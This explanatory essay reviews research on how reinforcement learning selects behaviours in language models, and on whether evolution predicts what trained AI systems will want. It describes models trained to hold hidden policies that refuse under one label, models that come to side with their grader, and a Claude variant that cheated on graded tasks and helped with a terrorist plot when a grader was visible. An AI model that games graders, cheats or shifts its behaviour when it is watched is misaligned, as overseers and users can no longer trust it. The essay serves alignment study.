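rate of change of log-odds = 2 × learning constant × g × π × (1 − π)

The formula follows from how GRPO works. If the model samples a behaviour with probability π and the behaviour earns g more reward than the alternatives, its average advantage is (1 − π) × g and theirs is −π × g. GRPO changes each score in proportion to the average advantage times the sampling probability. The behaviour's score therefore rises by π × (1 − π) × g and the alternatives' score falls by the same amount, so the gap between them grows by twice that amount, which gives the factor of 2.

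The result is the softmax policy gradient for two options, although Reflection AI calls it a "replicator-type equation". Under the replicator equation, log-odds would change in proportion to g alone, but under this formula they rise about 16 times as fast for a behaviour at 20% as for one at 1% with the same advantage.

A second equation forecasts reward:

rate of change of average reward = learning constant × standard deviation of reward within a group

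Under the replicator equation, average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of reward, so the rate equals the standard deviation instead. These two formulas assume different learning rules, so they are best seen as practical approximations rather than consequences of one exact law.

The developers estimated the learning constant from a single run and used the second equation to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, which means they accounted for about 62% of the variation between cases. Predictions based on pass@k alone had a correlation of 0.46 and accounted for about 21%.

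With the same constant, the first equation also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward functions. The developers used such predictions to change the rewards and filter the training data, which reduced rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

This is stronger evidence than fitting the Price equation to a finished run, because the forecasts used measurements from before RL and could have been wrong. However, the evidence concerns only behaviours that a grader can recognise in the text. Two motives that produce the same text would have the same g, so the equation could not distinguish them.

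### Selecting between two built-in policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built two hidden policies into a model to study what happens when selection favours one over the other. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice science question, using the same questions under both labels.

They then defined two characters, Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob, who does the reverse. Each begins an answer by giving their name, so the researchers can see which policy the model is using. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 examples taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, regardless of the label.

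In the second stage, the model was trained with RL on 480 questions with label A. It was rewarded for correct answers, regardless of the name.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as Alice | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Accuracy under label A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy under label B | 40% | 0% |

Alice's name spread although the reward did not target it, which fits Soubki and colleagues' definition of trait hitchhiking. Her refusals under label B spread with it. When the researchers trained the model under label B instead, Bob replaced Alice and accuracy under label A fell to zero.

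RL mostly restored an ability that the mixture had hidden. It taught the model little science, since the original Gemma model had scored 65.1% before any of this training. The model had also not forgotten how to answer the questions, because it still answered them under the other label.

If Alice's share doubled, accuracy under label A should have doubled too, but it rose only from 40% to 63%. The researchers traced the discrepancy to their test, which always took the model's most probable next token and so exaggerated small imbalances between Alice and Bob. In preliminary tests with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%, as the selection account predicts.

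The same pattern appeared with three other models of up to 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, and when the two policies reasoned in English and Chinese instead of giving names.

Larger mixtures produced more elaborate failures. In one, a model trained on any three of six task types learned to refuse the other three. In another, which used dated tasks, training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks still did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would therefore not improve it on the next year's tasks.

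The failures depend on the setup, in which the researchers made Alice refuse under label B and gave her a 50% share before RL began. The experiment therefore cannot show how often ordinary training produces such a policy. But the researchers did not build in the effect of RL on the mixture. RL could have taught Bob to answer under label A, or taught Alice to answer under both labels. Instead, it changed how often the model used each policy and left the policies much as they were.

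### Do models learn to side with the grader?

Training can accidentally teach a model the right behaviour for the wrong reason. In a well-known example, an RL agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin shows which of the two an agent has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a similar way to tell whether a model is trying to please the grader or help users.

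In most training, the grader and the users prefer the same behaviour. To separate their preferences, the researchers trained models further on invented documents, which described the grader as preferring one kind of behaviour and another party, such as the users or the developers, as preferring a different kind. If a model's behaviour then moves towards the grader's described preference and away from the other party's, the model is sensitive to the grader in particular.

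They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of one RL run that had no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. Each version received the same kind of documents, so the increase probably comes from the RL between versions. A general improvement in learning from documents would not easily explain it, because the documents also described what the other party wanted.

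They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training it to exploit flaws in its rewards. According to Apollo Research, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33% to 86%. This shows that the method can detect a tendency that the researchers trained into the model. The o3 result is better evidence about ordinary selection, because nobody trained o3 to favour the grader.

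Both results show how models act on beliefs that researchers supplied, but not how often a model thinks about its grader when nobody has told it what the grader wants. The o3 result also comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) used the same method to look for the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. RLVR did not make Olmo side more with the grader.

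Both findings can be correct. The models differ in their training tasks and probably in how much RL they received, and the toy model predicts reward-seeking only when that trait starts out common enough and training is varied enough. But because the toy model can accommodate either finding, neither one tests it. Testing it would require first measuring the starting probability of reward-seeking and the skill gap in both models.

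Another experiment suggests that such traits can depend on context. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model then cheated in other graded tasks but, like the normal version, refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests only when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

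This fits the idea that transfer depends on resemblance, where the relevant similarity is the presence of a grader. It also makes the term "reward-seeker" harder to apply, because the same model behaved like one in some settings and not in others.

### Who decides what counts as a pattern?

Insects can be sorted by colour, which anyone can check. Nobody has a similar list of a network's cognitive patterns, so the modeller has to choose the categories, and that choice can reverse a forecast. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reward-seeking. A tenth of those are skilful and earn a reward of 1, and the rest are clumsy and earn 0.2. All other answers earn 0.5. A modeller who treats reward-seeking as one category would predict that it declines, because its average reward is only 0.28, but one who counts skilful reward-seeking separately would predict that it spreads.

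| Category | Share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, skilful | 1% | 1.0 |
| Reward-seeking, clumsy | 9% | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 90% | 0.5 |

Reward-seeking, taken as a single category, has an average reward of 0.28. Under the replicator equation it becomes rarer at first, but the share of skilful answers keeps growing and reaches half of all answers after about 9 units of time. A modeller who treated the 0.28 average as fixed would wrongly expect reward-seeking to die out.

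*Physics of RL* can represent this case because it lets the skill of reward-seeking improve during training. One commenter on the post had thought of such improvement as selection among many kinds of reward-seeking, but found it clearer to treat the motive and its learnability separately. This separation accounts for differences in skill within a category, but the category's boundary is still a choice. Another commenter considered defining reward-seeking as whatever works across environments, then noticed that this definition would also include arithmetic.

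The post lists the division into two kinds of answer among its unrealistic assumptions. It argues that existing training runs are too complicated to test the assumptions one by one, and proposes building small models in which researchers can set the skill gap, learnability and transfer themselves. The categories in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment were clear because the researchers had created them, but a natural model would have no label identifying it as Alice or Bob.

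### Could the starting point decide the outcome?

Another objection is that, even if the categories are sound, reward may not select between them. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, stresses "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which patterns that are common before RL gain the most from it. Where several kinds of reasoning earn the same reward, earlier training may determine which one survives.

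A penalty for drifting from the original model makes the starting point matter permanently. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a strategy's log-odds settle at:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + (reward from the strategy ÷ strength of the penalty)

If the strategy brings a reward of 1 and the penalty strength is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 10. This raises a strategy's probability from 1% to 99.6%, but from one in a million to only about 2%, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, a small advantage can keep accumulating, but RL still cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never samples.

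Reflection AI wanted Beam to admit when it did not know an answer, but the model rarely did so before RL, so there was little for the reward to reinforce. The developers first added examples in which the model declined to answer, then used RL to teach it when to decline.

Supporters of the selection account can correctly reply that it already includes the starting probability. In *Physics of RL*, enough variety among training environments overcomes even a low starting probability. The dispute then depends on how often a model reasons about reward before RL and how many environments differ enough to count separately, both of which researchers would have to measure. A thousand coding tasks might count as a thousand environments or as only a few.

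### Patterns that share weights

Patterns of reasoning are also coupled through shared weights, so they do not compete independently. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gives a simple case in which training on one prompt changes a strategy's log-odds on that prompt, and changes its log-odds on a second prompt by c times as much, where c measures how strongly the two prompts are linked.

If c is 0.5 and the strategy starts at 1% on both prompts, training that raises it to about 36% on the first prompt also raises it to about 7% on the second. The reward on the second prompt does not affect this change. If c is negative, the strategy becomes rarer on the second prompt, even if it would have earned a high reward there.

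Beam's training produced such a spillover. Some tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, it also began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers added two graders to the reward for conversation, one to penalise unneeded content, such as pointless follow-up questions, and the other to penalise asking for clarification instead of answering. Someone forecasting the model's behaviour from the conversation rewards alone could have missed the problem.

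The toy model of reward-seeking allows for this kind of transfer between environments, but not for transfer between its two skills, local skill and skill at reward-seeking. A model that becomes better at programming will usually write better programs whether or not it is thinking about its grader. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that keeping the skills separate is probably unrealistic, but argues that a better version would make reward-seeking win more easily. In that version, local skill also improves the answers that reason about reward, while skill at reward-seeking improves only those answers.

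A commenter reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that if reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, reasoning about the grader is extra work and training should develop local skill alone. Which view is right probably depends on the task. Reasoning about the grader only lengthens the answer when the instructions already describe everything the grader checks, but if they leave something out, a model that infers what it is can get more reward than one that only follows the instructions.

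The behavioural selection model also leaves out reflection, which its proponents accept may matter more than anything it includes. A capable language model might reason about its own aims and revise them. Language models that keep memories and communicate could also pass motives to one another after deployment, as people do through culture. Researchers could not tell from the rewards earned in training which motives would spread this way.

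## Does human evolution show what trained AI systems will want?

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people now use contraception and hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. Some researchers take this as a warning about AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants.
2. Humans came to want other things, and now act on those wants in ways that leave fewer descendants.
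3. Training selects AI models for reward in a similar way.
4. Trained models may therefore want something other than reward, or something other than what their designers intended.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a well-known version of the argument from evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They used the term *mesa-optimizer* for a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and warned that this goal can differ from the criterion used to select the system. The human brain was their biological example.

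Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the comparison central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels, which hide nuts by instinct, probably without knowing that this will feed them later. The instinct evolved because squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to have descendants would need concepts of winter, food and mating. Its ancestors had to survive long before any squirrel's brain could hold such concepts, and a simple instinct could evolve much more easily.

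Humans similarly evolved to like sweetness because it used to be a sign of nutritious food. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology gave them more options.

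Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. If users reward flattery, a model may acquire an urge to flatter instead of a wish to help. Training data do not clearly separate "do what helps people" from "do what makes people say you helped", so a model could learn either. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, reads the book as claiming that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. That claim is stronger than the fourth step, which is only that a mismatch may occur.

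### Was leaving descendants the target?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, disputes the first step. Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target of selection. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of the pale version of a colour gene and 80 of the dark version. The breeder lets all the palest moths breed, but only some of the others. If there are then 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones, the pale version has multiplied by 45 and the dark version by 32.5, and those are their fitnesses. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and these numbers only describe the result. Natural selection also favours particular traits, and the favoured trait can change, as it did for the peppered moth.

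One critic replied that cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two cases. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines fitness. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and breed, which is why cleaner air could reverse the trend. Unlike "selection for dark wings", "selection for leaving descendants" describes both periods. The first step is therefore a reasonable summary of what the favoured traits had in common, although selection need not raise a population's average fitness.

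*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that evolution has a criterion but argues that humans are very successful by it. It estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by copies of their genes. If intelligence usually made species stop breeding, we might also expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out that way.

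Commenters answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, so a gene can spread even if it makes the species shrink, much as defectors spread in the prisoner's dilemma. They are right, so a large human population is not evidence that people pursue what selection favours. But it does show that creatures can do very well by a criterion for a long time while being motivated by other things. For most of history, people who wanted food, safety, sex and children left many descendants without ever thinking about their genes.

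### Have people stopped wanting what evolution favoured?

Sotala also thinks the second step is misleading. People inherited separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and they still act on all three. In a 2022 study, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers have smaller families than farmers because children are a burden to foragers but work on farms.

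On this view, human desires have stayed much the same while circumstances have changed how people balance them. An AI trained only to care about human welfare might keep its goal more reliably than people keep theirs, because it would have no competing desires.

Critics reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. A man today could also have hundreds of children with little effort by donating sperm, but very few try. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. They also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would mean that parents want healthy children and care little about copying their DNA.

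The thought experiment relies on a guess about how parents would choose, but the sperm-bank example is strong evidence that few people try to maximise their descendants. Sotala accepts a weak form of the argument, that a goal with good results in one setting may have different results in another. In the strong form, behaviour will depart from the original aim until it is unrecognisable. Falling birth rates support the weak form, but people's continuing attachment to their children counts against the strong one, at least with current technology.

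Modern contraception has also existed for only a few generations, so selection has had little time to change what people want. If 1% of people carried a heritable desire for larger families and left 5% more surviving children than everyone else, that desire would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to reach half the population. Selection might close the gap if conditions stayed the same for long enough. Developers can retrain a model much faster, but only if they notice the problem and still control the model.

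### Evolution or a lifetime of learning?

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope objects to the third step. Pope argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by setting the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, such as those that make sugar pleasant, and that each person's values then developed through experience. Training changes the network that makes the decisions, as learning changes a brain, so Pope thinks the relationship between what people found rewarding and what they came to value is a better analogy for AI training.

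What people find rewarding as they grow up is fairly closely related to what they come to value. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, even after becoming powerful. The match isn't perfect, since most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed someone they loved. In forecasting AI values, Pope initially gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to other evidence. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

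Pope also notes that there are billions of human lives to learn from but only one case of human evolution. But those lives are not independent evidence, because people have similar reward circuits.

In a later essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope adds that ancestral and modern humans come from separate training runs. People today grow up with ice cream and learn to like it by eating it. They were not raised in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city, whereas the usual worry about AI concerns a single trained system that meets new conditions.

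The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to new areas while its good behaviour does not. Pope thinks human abilities took off because people began to pass on what they learned, which made progress far faster. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Before culture, almost everything learned through those updates was lost at death. Pope's explanation doesn't apply to AI, because developers don't train a model for billions of steps and then delete it to make one small change to its design.

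*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that understanding how one case worked does not make it irrelevant to others. If it did, we would have to discard most arguments from comparison. This is a fair criticism of Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. But human evolution involved two levels of learning, which makes it weaker evidence about a process that has only one.

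Another reading keeps both levels, comparing evolution to AI developers, who choose the rewards, and a human lifetime to a training run. On this reading, modern diets show that a reward that led to healthy behaviour in one environment can lead to unhealthy behaviour in another. Developers can choose a reward with the same problem, but they can also change it during training, which evolution cannot do during a lifetime.

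The researcher Steven Byrnes had already argued that evolution is a poor model of how people will build advanced AI. Evolution had to discover the brain's learning algorithm by trial and error, whereas Byrnes expects people to write it themselves. But he still finds it plausible, based on human learning, that some kinds of AI will come to care about odd things that merely went along with reward in training. Rejecting the comparison with evolution therefore does not refute the fourth step.

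### A desire that nobody had

Pope's most important point is that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. In the Price equation, a desire that nobody has does not vary, so its selection term is zero, however many children it would have produced.

Hubinger and colleagues had also noted that early humans could not observe DNA or work out how their actions affected their fitness. To make them want fitness, their genes would have had to supply a ready-made model of both. Desires for food or relief from pain need much less built-in information, because people can sense food and pain directly.

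Language models do not face this obstacle. Pretraining gives them concepts of human welfare, and also of graders and rewards, before reinforcement learning starts. Training can therefore reinforce the intended goal, but it can also reinforce several unintended ones. Humans' failure to value fitness is weak evidence that a model will fail to learn a goal it can already represent, though the model still might not adopt that goal.

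A network can hold far more information than a genome, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters. They argue that genes had to use simple solutions, and that the simplest way to make people seem friendly was to make them really care about their friends. In their view, a large network can instead learn a huge number of friendly-sounding responses without caring about anyone.

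*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that the same capacity is a reason for hope, because training can build in concepts as complex as human welfare, which would be extremely hard to breed into dogs. But capacity alone doesn't settle whether a system will care about human welfare, because a large network has room for both real concern and a convincing imitation. If both earn the same reward, training does not directly favor either.

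The essay's main proposal is to compare training with dog breeding, since breeders and developers both choose what to reward and in which environment. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and the breeds that attack people unprompted were mostly bred for aggression. This is encouraging evidence that selection can produce the intended behaviour. But dogs have never had much power over people, and the essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners they liked better.

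A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar argument from experience, noting that people constantly train deep-learning systems for very specific tasks. The success of such training is good evidence about how a model will behave on similar tasks, but weaker evidence about the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a model has options it never had in training.

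### Does a model come to want reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. In the simplest policy-gradient update, reward is a multiplier that sets how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation produced the action. If a model earns reward while reasoning about how to fix a program, the update strengthens that reasoning but does not insert a desire for reward. In a comment that Pope quotes in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Turner likewise argued that someone who never thinks about genetic fitness cannot come to value it, because there is no such thought for reward to reinforce.

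If Turner is right, a model that doesn't pursue reward is normal and need not be a failure. But the agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin pursued neither reward nor the coin. Safety depends on whether the model's goal is the one its designers intended.

The main criticism came from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He agreed that training need not produce a model that cares purely about reward, but thought Turner's argument was too weak to show that reward-seeking is unlikely. He argued that because human graders make mistakes, a model can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the grader will reward than by doing the task, so training would favour that reasoning wherever it arose. He also doubted that humans are a good example, because people's fear of death and their hopes for their children do not look like products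 of reinforcement learning alone.

Byrnes replied that a model which already cared about its task might avoid experiences that would change its goal, as people avoid cocaine because they do not want to become addicted. To do this, the model would have to understand its own training and be able to influence what it encounters. In RLVR the developers choose the prompts, so the model can influence its training only through the answers it gives.

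A simple calculation shows how both Turner and Christiano could be right. Suppose a grader makes a mistake on 1% of tasks. On those tasks, a model that aims for a high score gets 1 and a model that aims to do the task properly gets 0. They do equally well on the rest, so score-seeking has an average advantage of 0.01. If score-seeking starts with a 1% share, the replicator equation raises that share to only 2.7% after 100 units of time, but to 50% after about 460. If the grader makes mistakes on 10% of tasks, the share reaches 50% after about 46 units. Turner's claim is about what each update reinforces, and Christiano's is about which motives eventually become most common. Tests on real models have so far found signs of growing sensitivity to the grader in o3 but not in Olmo 3.

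### Which claims follow from the mathematics?

Human evolution shows that selection can produce creatures that do not want what selection favours. The equations show how this is possible, since a motive affects relative fitness only through the behaviour it causes, but they do not show how often it happens.

| Claim | What the equations imply |
|---|---|
| A creature or model need not want what selection favoured | This is possible under any selection process, since different motives can cause the same behaviour |
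| Selection can't spread a goal that nobody has | This is true until mutation, sampling or earlier training introduces the goal |
| A flawed grader favours score-seeking over the intended goal | This is true under the replicator equation if both motives exist and score-seeking earns more on average, but shared weights can change the result |
| A trained model will probably have an unintended goal | This depends on which goals exist before training, how common they are and how they transfer between tasks |
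| An unintended goal will be disastrous in a more powerful model | The equations do not address this, because they cover only the situations in which selection took place |

If a wish to help and a wish for approval earn the same reward on every training task, the replicator equation leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The two might still lead to very different behaviour on a task where helping someone means telling them something unwelcome. To predict what the model will do on such tasks, researchers need to measure the starting ratio and test the model on them, and the history of human evolution cannot substitute for either.
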